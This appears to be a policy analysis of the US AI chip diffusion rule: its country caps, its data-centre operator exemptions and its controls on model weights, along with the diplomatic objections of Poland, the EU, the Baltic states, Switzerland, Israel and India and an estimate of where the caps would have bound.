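BIS set no allocations for 2028 onwards, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry. It said the three-year figures would give companies predictability, but large data centres take years to plan and build. A company that chose a site in Poland in 2026 might not have needed its chips until 2028, and could not have known whether it could import them.

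It was unclear what would happen after 2027 if BIS set no new caps. CSIS assumed that imports could resume, but BIS wrote that its licensing policies would continue to apply unless it changed the regulation. On a strict reading, a country that had used up its allocation would have remained under the policy of denial in January 2028 until BIS published a new allocation.

### One number for India and Malta

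Every second-tier country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" in Rhodium Group's words, had the same allocation of 49,900 H100s. That would have been one for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. The 17 second-tier members of the EU had a combined allocation of almost 850,000 H100s, 17 times India's, although India has several times their population.

Setting the same cap for every country makes some sense if the aim is to limit the size of clusters, because a cluster of 50,000 chips can train the same model in Malta as in India. But the White House also described the cap as a supply for local services, and demand for those grows with a country's population and economy. The cap did not reflect the risk of diversion either, since Switzerland and Yemen received the same amount.

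The SIA (2025), which represents American chipmakers and so had sales at stake, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and objected to country quotas on mainstream computing products regardless of their use. CNAS (2025) wanted a narrower version that kept cap-like restrictions on countries that could overtake the United States in AI (it named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia) and let small quantities of chips flow easily. This could have spared Malta and perhaps India, but Washington would have had to say openly which partners it saw as potential rivals.

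## Exemptions for approved data-centre operators

The national caps did not apply to companies that BIS had approved as validated end users. The diffusion rule split the October 2024 data-centre programme into two kinds of status. A company from the United States or a first-tier country could apply for universal status, which let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. A company from a second-tier country could apply only for national status, which covered a single country.

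Chips bought under either status did not count against the host country's allocation, according to the public page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A second-tier country could therefore host far more than 50,000 H100s if approved companies chose to build there. Rhodium Group described partnerships with approved cloud companies as a way to circumvent the cap. BIS wanted companies to take this route because approval required them to accept its security conditions.

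### Universal status

A company with universal status had to respect limits on where it put its chips:

- No more than 25% of its AI computing power could be outside the United States and the first tier.
- No more than 7% could be in any single second-tier country.
- A US company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

BIS measured a company's AI computing power by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the most strictly controlled chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A US cloud company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have placed 250,000 of them in the second tier, with at most 70,000 in any one country. It could have reached this 7% limit in three countries and had 40,000 chips left for a fourth, so second-tier governments would have competed for a limited supply even from the largest cloud companies.

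Because the limits were percentages, a company could raise its allowance abroad by building more at home. For each chip in the second tier, it needed three in the United States or the first tier. To put 100,000 H100s in one second-tier country, a company would have needed more than 1.4 million worldwide. This favoured the biggest American cloud companies. According to Patel and colleagues, the rule arguably made it easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon to deploy chips overseas.

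The percentages were close to the industry's existing distribution of capacity. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, reported that the United States already had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that the United States and the first-tier countries together had more than three-quarters. A company that had concentrated its expansion in one second-tier country could still have exceeded the 7% limit.

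BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. Once approved, a company did not need separate approval for each new country, but it had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new data centre. It also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could require a licence for such moves.

### National status

A company with national status had a quota in place of percentage limits. The quota applied to each company in each country and rose over time:

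| Period | Quota (million TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
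| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These figures are cumulative, so a company that had installed 60,000 H100s by June 2025 could have added 20,000 in the following quarter. As with the country allocation, newer chips would have used up the quota faster. CSIS calculated that the 2027 quota would cover about 140,700 B200s or 84,400 GB300s.

BIS did not limit the number of approved companies in a country. If it had approved five operators in Poland, they could have had 1.6 million H100s between them in 2027. In practice, the total for a second-tier country depended mostly on how many companies BIS was willing to approve.

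BIS meant the quotas to keep each operator about a year behind the frontier, but Oracle's planned Abilene site for OpenAI would have more than three times the computing power that the 2027 quota allowed.

American companies may also have had a reason to apply for national status. BIS wrote that companies from anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply "with certain limitations", which it did not specify. A company with 1 million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Poland under the 7% limit, compared with 100,000 at the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027 under the national quota. However, the company would have needed a separate approval for every country, and BIS could add location-specific requirements.

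### Conditions for host governments

Both kinds of operator had to meet 19 sets of conditions, which AGORA reproduces. Many were ordinary security measures, but some affected a host country's dealings with China and its control over its own infrastructure.

An operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in China or another embargoed country. It also had to stop depending on equipment and services that the US telecommunications regulator had listed as security risks, including those of Huawei and ZTE. This could have been expensive for operators in countries where low prices had made Chinese network equipment common. Operators also had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and follow US restrictions on investing in Chinese technology, even if they were not American.

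Security had to match FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. A FedRAMP-accredited assessor had to certify compliance every year, and BIS could inspect records and facilities itself. The operator also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not say who might seize them, but a host government would be the most obvious candidate.

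Twice a year, each operator had to report how many chips it had at each site. An operator with national status also had to give BIS a list of its customers, and its application had to name potential customers unless the law prevented this. The application also had to explain how the operator could prove that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long the chips took to answer a signal from a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server.

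BIS could forbid an operator from serving military or intelligence agencies whose activities BIS considered a security or human-rights risk. The wording also covered agencies of countries that were not under embargo. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave G42 as an example of a company that could get much higher limits by promising, among other things, not to use its chips for large-scale surveillance.

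Operators with national status would probably also have needed an arrangement between governments, but the regulation is inconsistent. One paragraph requires such an arrangement with the company's own government for eligibility, while another says only that assurances from the host government "may be sought" first. CSIS read the rule as strongly encouraging applicants to obtain the assurances before applying. If either government later ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the operator's status and stop companies with universal status from operating in that country.

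MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, wrote that the framework would force second-tier countries and companies to choose sides. That seems fair for national status, which required a company to give up Chinese suppliers and probably required its government to reach an agreement with Washington. But a country that refused could still have imported chips under its ordinary allocation.

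### Controls on the most advanced models

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights). BIS added these weights to the control list under a new export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091. It reasoned that anyone who obtained the weights could more easily remove the model's safeguards, and could copy the model and send it anywhere.

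The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS explained how to count them using a simple network with *N* weights. Each item of training data requires 2*N* operations to produce an output and 4*N* to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on *D* items takes

6 × *N* × *D* operations.

By this formula, a model with 1 trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Later fine-tuning also counted, as did some of the computing used to generate artificial training data. Counting the computing for artificial data made it harder for a developer to stay below the threshold by shifting work to another model.

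The effective threshold could rise as open models improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, because an adversary could download a better open one. To give developers some certainty, BIS specified that the number of operations needed to match the best open model should not fall when more efficient training methods appeared.

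Companies from the United States and the first tier could store controlled weights in second-tier countries if the site was secure enough. BIS would presume denial for recipients headquartered elsewhere. An approved Polish operator could therefore have owned hundreds of thousands of chips without being allowed to host the most advanced American models on them. An American company in Warsaw could have done so. Polish customers could still have used the models over the internet, since BIS placed no new restrictions on that kind of access. (In June 2026 it went further in one case and told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount.)

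The control covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. A Polish company that trained a model above the threshold would have needed a US licence to export its weights, or even to transfer them to another company in Poland, unless it published the weights.

Approved operators also needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model in a second-tier country, or to rent computing power anywhere to a second-tier company for training one. They could run finished models for customers and fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% as many operations as its original training. It was less clear whether a customer could train a very large model that it promised to publish. CSIS pointed out that a cloud company could not be sure in advance that the customer would keep its promise, and might refuse the job.

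Without the training ban, the quotas would not have prevented such training, because 320,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine days. BIS relied on operators to obey the ban, and enforced it through audits and the threat of losing their status. The ban did not cover companies that bought chips under ordinary licences, although BIS could have written a similar condition into a licence. Without such a condition, a Polish company with 50,000 H100s could legally have trained a model that an approved operator with six times as many chips was banned from training.

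### A worked example: Poland

Poland could receive its full national cap, plus the allowance for one Polish operator approved by BIS, plus as many chips as a US cloud company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s was allowed to place there.

| | Ordinary licences under the national cap | One approved Polish operator | One US cloud company with universal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum at the end of 2025 | 49,900 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 70,000 H100s |
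| Maximum in 2027 | 49,900 H100s | 320,000 H100s | 70,000 H100s, or more if the company grew |
| Owner of the chips | The buyers | The Polish operator | The US company |
| Who chooses the customers | The buyers | The operator, which reports them to BIS | The US company |
| Hosting the most advanced closed models | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Allowed at secure sites |
| Training models above the threshold | No general ban | Only with BIS's permission | Only with BIS's permission |

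The total in 2027 would have been about 440,000 H100s, almost nine times the national cap. The EU plans to build AI Factories, publicly supported computing centres for researchers and smaller companies, with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, according to Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*. The national cap would have covered two centres of that size, and the approved operator's quota almost 13.

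Buyers under the national cap would have had the most freedom in how they used their chips. They would have owned the chips and would not have had to give BIS regular lists of customers, though a licence could have imposed conditions. But some of these buyers could have been foreign companies.

An approved operator would have given Poland by far the most domestically owned computing power. Filling the 2027 quota with H100s would have cost about $8 billion at early 2025 prices, excluding buildings and electricity. The operator would have chosen its own customers and kept the profits. But it would have depended on Washington for new chips, and BIS could have ended its status if it broke the conditions or the two governments fell out. It would also have needed permission to sell the chips to another company, even within Poland.

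The US company would have decided how many chips to send, which customers to serve and when to move the chips elsewhere. Polish authorities would have had jurisdiction over the site but little say in those decisions. The company could have sent at most 70,000 chips, and Poland was not guaranteed any. If the company had already placed 250,000 in Malaysia, India and other second-tier countries, it would have had to install more at home or in the first tier before sending any to Poland.

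The Polish operator had the largest allowance, but the American company could probably have started sooner. The American company already worked to similar security standards, while the Polish operator might have had to replace Chinese equipment and wait for its government to negotiate. The provisions on national status also set no target for processing applications, unlike the 30-day target for universal status. CSIS argued that this delay would push data-centre owners in the second tier to lease their sites to American cloud companies, because they had loans to repay and could not leave their buildings empty.

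A lease would have brought chips to Poland without giving a Polish company control over them. A Polish landlord could have supplied the building, electricity and guards, but the regulation required anyone who operated chips for an owner with universal status to have that status too. A Polish company could not get it, so the American company would have had to run the chips itself or hire an operator from the United States or a first-tier country. The excluded governments complained, among other things, about this dependence on American cloud companies.

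## Objections from the excluded governments

The European Commission objected to the rule on 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration released it. Poland and the Baltic states followed within the week, and Switzerland and Israel began talks with Washington. These governments differed on how badly the caps would hurt them. Most wanted to know why they had been left out, but Washington gave none of them a public explanation.

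The change of administration made an answer less likely. The Biden officials who had approved the list left office on 20 January, and their successors had until 15 May, when exporters would have to comply, to decide what to do with it. For most of those four months, the excluded governments were lobbying officials who had not chosen the 18 countries and had not yet settled their own policy.

### Poland

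The rule came at an awkward moment for the Polish government. A week earlier the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, had told parliament that Poland would lead Europe in building AI factories, as Notes from Poland (2025) reported. The government had also announced plans to invest 1 billion zloty (about €235 million) in AI, including a Polish language model.

On 15 January Gawkowski called the American decision "incomprehensible" and said that it had no businesslike basis. It was "a bad signal for Poland", he told reporters, because it showed that Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally. His ministry added that nobody had consulted it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). (PAP is the Polish state news agency.)

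His deputy, Dariusz Standerski, was calmer. He said on Polish Radio the same day that the limit might not halt AI development in Poland in the short term. He also said the embassy in Washington had asked the Americans why they had put Poland in the second tier.

In March Standerski (2025) sent the speaker of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, a dated account of what the government had done since. The main steps were:

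- **14 January:** Polish officials told US embassy staff at the foreign ministry that the ranking could make Poland less attractive to investors. The embassy staff could not say which factors had kept Poland out of the first tier.
- **15 January:** Deputy foreign minister Jakub Wiśniewski expressed regret to the US ambassador, Mark Brzezinski. The American side promised further talks at both technical and political level.
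- **16 January:** Officials from three ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They asked for a change in Poland's favour and pointed out that Poland had just taken over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The Americans suggested that they might review the decision but gave no details.
- **21–24 January:** Polish representatives discussed the rule with American companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos.
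- **22 January:** Michał Baranowski, a deputy minister for economic development, met the Commerce Department official responsible for Europe and Eurasia.
- **28–29 January:** Standerski told two committees of the European Parliament that the decision was arbitrary and had no substantive basis.

Progress then slowed. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported in early February that the new administration would collect comments from governments and companies until 15 May. In March, Poland's embassy in Washington was still trying to arrange a meeting with the administration, and the Polish digital ministry was preparing a formal comment.

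Members of the Sejm also asked what Poland itself could have done differently. Aleksandra Uznańska-Wiśniewska asked how the ministry was trying to get the cap doubled, and whether it had prepared any controls it could offer Washington as a guarantee. Standerski described no such controls in his reply. The steps he listed were mostly attempts to change Poland's ranking, understandably, since no assurances could have moved Poland into the first tier.

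Krzysztof Szczucki asked whether the Americans had imposed the limit because Poland had no law excluding "high-risk suppliers" from its networks, a phrase that in practice usually refers to Chinese companies such as Huawei. Standerski (2025) replied by listing Poland's spending on cybersecurity and its teams' work with American agencies, including the NSA and CIA, but did not address the missing law. The question was a good one, because BIS required approved data-centre operators to stop depending on Huawei and so evidently cared about Chinese equipment. But no American official is on record as telling Poland that this was the reason for the limit.

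A third member, Maciej Małecki, accused the government of letting Washington relegate Poland to Europe's technological periphery. Standerski (2025) replied that the caps were incomprehensible given Poland's record as a partner, and that Poland did not intend to be marginalised.

### The European Commission

The European Commission's public response was brief and polite. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's own interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, and Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, said they had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the next one.

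Virkkunen was blunter in private. She told Standerski on 16 January that she had called Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, to express deep concern. She told him that discrimination between member states was incompatible with single-market principles and that the EU expected Washington to treat all 27 members as first-tier countries. She also said she could not understand why the Americans had put Poland, such a strong ally, in the second tier.

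Poland used its presidency to keep the subject on the EU's agenda. On 28 January the Polish government's committee for the presidency adopted the position that the rule undermined the digital single market, broke the EU's unity as a trading bloc and set a dangerous precedent. The committee also encouraged the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service to negotiate on behalf of all 27 members, including the ten that had nothing to gain. On 6 February member states sent the Commission the national positions it had requested.

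The European Parliament debated the rule on 11 February, after Borys Budka, a Polish member, put a question to the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs to hold wide-ranging debates on transatlantic relations*. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records that the members behind the question argued that the rule jeopardised the EU's common approach to AI. The debate ended without a resolution, so the Parliament took no formal position.

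On 19 February Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior official in the European Commission's trade department, told the European Parliament's trade committee that the United States "has simply not given us an explanation for their choice". Some members were annoyed that the Commission knew so little. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*, talks were on hold because the American side was waiting for decisions on AI policy.

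### The Baltic states and Portugal

Estonia's ministers used the strongest language. Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna called the decision "completely thoughtless and harmful" in a post on X that SpaceDaily quoted. Prime Minister Kristen Michal complained that someone in the US administration had decided to divide Europe in two and put some of NATO's biggest contributors on "list number 2" (The Baltic Times, *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'*, 2025). He promised to raise the complaint with the outgoing administration through diplomatic and economic channels.

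Lithuania's economy minister, Lukas Savickas, said he would ask the US ambassador the next day where his country had gone wrong. "If there is something we can fix, it has to be done," he told the public broadcaster LRT (*US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls*, 2025). Lithuania should have done well if Washington was ranking countries by their willingness to stand up to Beijing. In 2021 it had let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius under its own name, and China had retaliated by blocking much of Lithuania's trade.

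The three Baltic foreign ministers then issued a joint statement, which The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (2025) reported on 17 January. It was much milder than Tsahkna's post. The ministers said the decision risked "creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and undermining their national AI ecosystems, and they offered to work with the Commission and Washington. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* cites the exact paragraph of the regulation that lists the favoured countries. The ministers wanted to be on that list and did not ask Washington to abandon the rule.

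Portugal was also surprised by its exclusion. ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases* reported, without a named source, that Washington could reverse the decision after the comment period, and that Portugal's closeness to China was an irritant. This is more explanation than American officials gave Warsaw or Brussels, but neither Washington nor Lisbon had confirmed it.

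### Switzerland

Swiss economics minister Guy Parmelin told the newspaper NZZ that the ranking was not transparent and that his government first had to understand why Switzerland had been excluded. "Are they security concerns? Do they want to slow down development in Switzerland?" he asked, according to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*. When NZZ asked whether Washington had originally put Switzerland on the favoured list and then removed it, Parmelin avoided the question, citing the talks under way.

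He mainly argued that the Americans were hurting themselves. ETH Zurich, the country's leading technical university, relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, and its research produces innovations that matter to the United States. The economics ministry added that Google and many other American companies run research centres in Switzerland.

In January the Swiss government asked Washington to clarify the ranking and hoped to avert the restrictions before they took effect. By April it was seeking full access to AI chips. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs confirmed that it had hired the American law firm Akin Gump, one of Washington's biggest lobbying firms, to help, but would not discuss the details or the cost. The contract became public only because US law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*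 (2025).

President Trump had just announced tariffs of 31% on Swiss goods, a bigger problem for Switzerland than the chip rule. The contract with Akin Gump also allowed for lobbying against them. The head of the State Secretariat was in Washington that week to prepare a visit by Parmelin and the Swiss president.

### Israel

Israel's parliament reacted more loudly than its government. At an emergency meeting of the Knesset's innovation committee, its chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, warned that the United States was signalling that Israel did not fit the American vision for AI. She said the restrictions could undermine Israel's "strategic edge". At the same meeting, Lieutenant Colonel Elad Dvir, head of AI at the defence ministry, said Israel was negotiating with the United States over how much freedom it would have. According to Ynetnews' *Left out of the future*, the defence establishment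 was also speeding up its chip purchases before the restrictions took full effect.

Israeli buyers would have avoided the licence applications by buying early, but not necessarily the cap, which BIS meant to apply to everything exported since 1 January.

According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli technology industry feared that the rule would delay the installation of new chips and slow the growth of local companies. However, two executives who addressed the Knesset committee mostly blamed Israel for a weakness that, in their view, the American cap had exposed. Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade, said that the country had for years failed to keep pace with changes in AI. The venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg complained of "government ineptitude".

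Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* (2025) suggested on the day of the announcement that a special effort with the Trump administration could reverse the decision. Some members of Congress wanted to scrap the whole regulation, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe. Doing so would have freed Israel along with every other capped country.

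### India, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had already needed licences, so the rule did not demote them. It gave them a published allocation and a formal route to larger numbers, but they wanted far more chips than the allocation allowed. The Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, took his country's investment plans directly to the White House in March 2025, and the Gulf states later obtained chip agreements of their own.

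India, which faced a new licence requirement and the same cap as Malta, also pursued the matter directly with Washington. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Trump in February, the two leaders promised a joint roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India.

Poland complained that Washington had separated it from its partners in a single market, and that it had stood beside American troops in the same alliance. Singapore and Malaysia could make neither complaint, though on paper they lost as much as Poland did, since they too had been able to import advanced chips without a licence. Polish commentators were also insulted by the countries Poland was now grouped with. Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) listed it alongside Mongolia and Nigeria.

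### Loss of status

Poland and Estonia objected most strongly to their rank, and many people outside government shared that objection. PTI, a Polish association of IT professionals, wrote to the US embassy on 27 January asking the new administration to move Poland to the first category. PTI's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025) cites the American soldiers stationed in Poland, the country's large purchases of American weapons and its part in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The association wrote that moving up would confirm Poland's role "as a close ally of the USA". Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, saw the ranking as a judgement on Poland's technological future and wrote that second-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence".

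The Biden administration called the 18 favoured countries "key allies and partners", and Raimondo described the aim as a "trusted technological ecosystem". The administration did not say that the capped countries were poor allies, but this language was bound to offend them. It also left their complaint unanswered, because the US embassy in Warsaw could not say what Poland lacked.

Poland and Estonia cited troops, weapons and contributions to NATO, but BIS's published criteria concerned controls on the diversion of technology and the conditions for using AI in the common interest. An excellent military ally can still have weak export controls, so Poland's service in Afghanistan didn't show that it met those criteria. CEPA sensibly suggested that Washington publicly state any security concerns and set out what Poland and the Baltic states would have to do to reach the first tier.

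The Trump administration later accepted this complaint more fully than any other. When BIS announced in May that it would rescind the rule, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (The Portugal News, 2025).

### Economic harm

The excluded governments were less sure about the economic damage. Virkkunen told Raimondo that the caps would hold back trustworthy AI in Europe, but Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said only that they "may potentially" affect current and future supercomputers. Five of the nine supercomputers that the EU's joint programme had commissioned were in capped countries (Luxembourg, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal), and it planned three more in Greece, Poland and Hungary, which were also capped, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US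 export restrictions* (2025).

Standerski weakened his own government's case when he said in the radio interview on 15 January that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit. That would be fewer than 5,000 H100s.

Reports of the interview differ on what the 10% measures. Notes from Poland describes it as what the country "currently uses", while CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025) describes it as what Poland would use in 2025. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, gave a similar figure, about 5,000, for the advanced chips already installed in Poland, mostly in universities and research centres.

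Chips imported before 2025 did not count against the cap, so if the figure covers those chips, Poland still had its full allocation. If it covers imports for 2025, three years at the same rate would have used less than 30% of the allocation. On any of these readings, Polish demand would have had to grow several times over before the cap limited imports.

Standerski accepted this for 2025 and 2026 but said the limit was a problem in the long term. His figure covered what Poland was buying at the time, while the government was worried about data centres it hoped to attract later. Wójtowicz and Zaręba largely agreed, judging that 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective model but not enough for private companies in the second tier to create leading ones.

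Other people in the capped countries also doubted that much would change in the short term. In *Will Lithuania be affected by US chip export controls?* (Deveikis, 2025), Lithuanian importers of AI chips said the controls would not affect them. In Estonia, the foreign minister was calling the controls harmful, but according to the headline of ERR News' *TalTech professor*, the computer science professor Tanel Tammet thought they would make little difference.

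The White House answered the economic complaint by citing the exemptions, especially the one for smaller orders from universities, medical institutions and research organisations (Law Society of Ireland, *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*).

This answer was reasonable for most universities, but not for the largest research computers. ETH Zurich's national supercomputing centre had opened Alps in 2024 with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, about six times what the small-order exemption allowed one buyer in a year. Alps itself was unaffected, but a successor of the same size would have needed a licence and used a fifth of Switzerland's allocation. Holger Hoos, a German AI researcher, expected the EU's planned AI factories to be outdated within three years and to need new chips, so the rule could affect even sites that had already secured their first supply.

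### A divided single market

The rule interfered with two freedoms inside the EU, a complaint only the EU and its members could make. Goods move between EU countries without customs checks, and companies from one member state can set up in another on equal terms.

Davies (2025), in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, gives the example of a buyer who orders chips in Germany and wants to take them to Austria. This is ordinary trade within the EU's single market but a reexport under US law, and Davies asks whether the importer would have to apply for a licence in Austria. The application would have gone to BIS in Washington. No customs officer would have stopped the chips at the border, so the main safeguard was the certificate the German buyer had signed.

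The headquarters test raised a similar problem, because it treated a Polish company in Frankfurt differently from a German one. EU law forbids member states to discriminate between European companies in this way. It does not bind the United States, so the Commission could only ask Washington to treat the EU as a single bloc.

A line between Germany and Austria is also very hard to police, because nobody records what crosses it. If BIS believed that chips were less safe in Vienna than in Munich, it was relying on buyers' certificates to keep them in Munich. This difficulty is a good reason to treat all 27 EU members alike, but it does not show which tier they should be in. Hoos warned that the Trump administration might extend the restrictions to exempt countries, and said of Germany, "We should be worried."

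The Biden administration does not seem to have given a public answer to this complaint, and Virkkunen's account of her call with Raimondo does not mention one. The administration's best defence is probably that the EU is not a single bloc in export control, since some members have national controls that, as Davies notes, the EU as a whole does not share.

Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at MERICS, told Davies that the choice of European countries was "baffling". She suggested that Washington might have left out those with less advanced AI industries. She thought that would be "a little short-sighted", because a country like Portugal might not be buying chips for big data centres now but could be in five years.

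### Uncertainty for investors

Standerski thought the rule's unpredictability was a problem whatever the size of the cap. In remarks quoted by Small Wars Journal, he said that the map of countries was "tentatively set for 2027" but that a new administration might "arrange the world completely differently". He said this made it hard to plan over several years and caused problems for public procurement, in Poland and elsewhere in Europe. A ministry that signs a contract for a supercomputer needs to know that the supplier will be able to deliver all the chips.

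The EU wanted to support several AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and countries were competing to host them. One gigafactory would have needed twice Portugal's entire allocation, while neighbouring Spain faced no such limit. According to ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that the American limits were "relevant practical considerations" for any large project, but added that Portugal had other advantages. A bidder in Portugal would have had to find an approved operator or gamble that the US would change the rule.

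BIS had claimed that three-year caps would be predictable, and the comment period gave governments a chance to argue for changes. But the possibility of changes also made planning harder. Washington told Polish officials that it might review their ranking, which was good news for the diplomats but still gave investors nothing to rely on. An investor choosing between Warsaw and Berlin could avoid the uncertainty by choosing Berlin.

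### Public protest, private bargaining and threats

Poland, Estonia, Lithuania, Latvia and the European Commission protested publicly while lobbying in private. Switzerland criticised the ranking in one newspaper interview and then relied mainly on direct talks and a hired lobbyist. The Israeli government also worked mostly through private talks, while members of parliament and the press criticised it publicly.

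None of these governments appears to have threatened to withhold cooperation from the United States. The EU has a law, the anti-coercion instrument, that allows it to restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on its members. Members of the European Parliament asked about it on 19 February, but in connection with Trump's tariffs, and Rubinacci said it was too early to discuss.

The threats that did circulate came from commentators. Hoos pointed out that Europe might have leverage because American chip companies depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML, but he called using it extremely risky because it could destroy one of Europe's own leading companies. According to a Project Syndicate article, Central and Eastern Europeans might look to China if they could not rely on America. This threat was not very credible in early 2025. Davies reported that other countries were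 unlikely to turn to Chinese chips in the near future. Poland and the Baltic states also depend on the United States for protection against Russia, and turning to China would have made them look like less loyal allies.

The Americans had more leverage than the Europeans. Matthew Eitel of CEPA told Davies that Washington could fairly easily move a country to another tier if it wanted to. He imagined the Trump administration refusing to raise a country's cap until the country spent more on defence or joined a peacekeeping force in Ukraine. Hmaidi doubted this because the rule rested on national security, and Trump would find it hard to persuade security officials in his own administration to trade security for other concessions. She thought tariffs were a better tool for winning those concessions.

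In May, the EU's member states agreed on the next steps towards adding advanced AI chips to the EU's common list of controlled dual-use goods, and backed this with a joint political declaration. The aim was to tighten controls on exports from the EU and "promote trust between transatlantic partners", according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). This was the most substantial European offer and, of all the responses, came closest to meeting BIS's published demand for measures against diversion, but it attracted little attention. The agreement also suggests that BIS had some grounds for concern about Europe, although the gap in the common list affected Germany as well as Poland, unless a country had filled it with national controls.

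Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, was due to sign the declaration on 22 May. Nine days earlier, BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule.

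## Would the caps have hurt allies or helped China?

Critics warned that the caps would hold back AI in friendly countries, and that those countries would then buy Chinese chips. BIS never enforced the caps, so neither effect could show up in trade figures. But the caps can still be compared with the chips these countries owned and planned to buy, and any shortfall can be compared with what Chinese suppliers could have sold them.

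### Where the caps would have bound

Poland protested loudly but would have lost little in the first two years. Wójtowicz and Zaręba counted about 5,000 advanced chips in the country. If Poland had imported that many H100-equivalents in 2025 and doubled its imports every year, it would have imported 35,000 by the end of 2027, well under the cap of 49,900. If it had tripled them every year, it would have hit the cap in the second half of 2027.

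Other capped countries had projects of very different sizes:

| Project | H100-equivalents | Share of the country's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed in Poland, early 2025 | 5,000 | 10% |
| Israel's national AI supercomputer | 9,100 | 18% |
| A Swiss successor to Alps, at the same size | 10,800 | 22% |
| H100s and H200s in India's first public AI tender | 14,400 | 29% |
| Nscale's site for Microsoft at Sines, Portugal | 47,800 | 96% |

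In January 2025 the MERICS analyst Antonia Hmaidi suggested that Portugal might be buying chips for big data centres in five years. Nine months later, in October, the British cloud company Nscale agreed to install about 12,600 GB300s for Microsoft at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, from early 2026. That contract alone would have used almost all of Portugal's three-year allocation.

India would probably have reached its cap early too. By January 2025 a government programme had lined up suppliers for about 14,400 H100s and H200s, though some may already have been in the country and so would not have counted toward it. By the end of the year the programme had about 38,000 chips of various kinds, and in February 2026 the government said it would add 20,000 more. These figures leave out private buyers. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*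 (2025) described the cap as sufficient for much commercial use in most countries, but predicted that India would hit it quickly.

Developers usually describe larger sites by their electricity supply. A rack of 72 GB200s draws up to 130 kilowatts, and a national allocation would have bought about 19,750 GB200s, so the whole allocation would have needed

19,750 ÷ 72 × 130 kW ≈ 36 megawatts.

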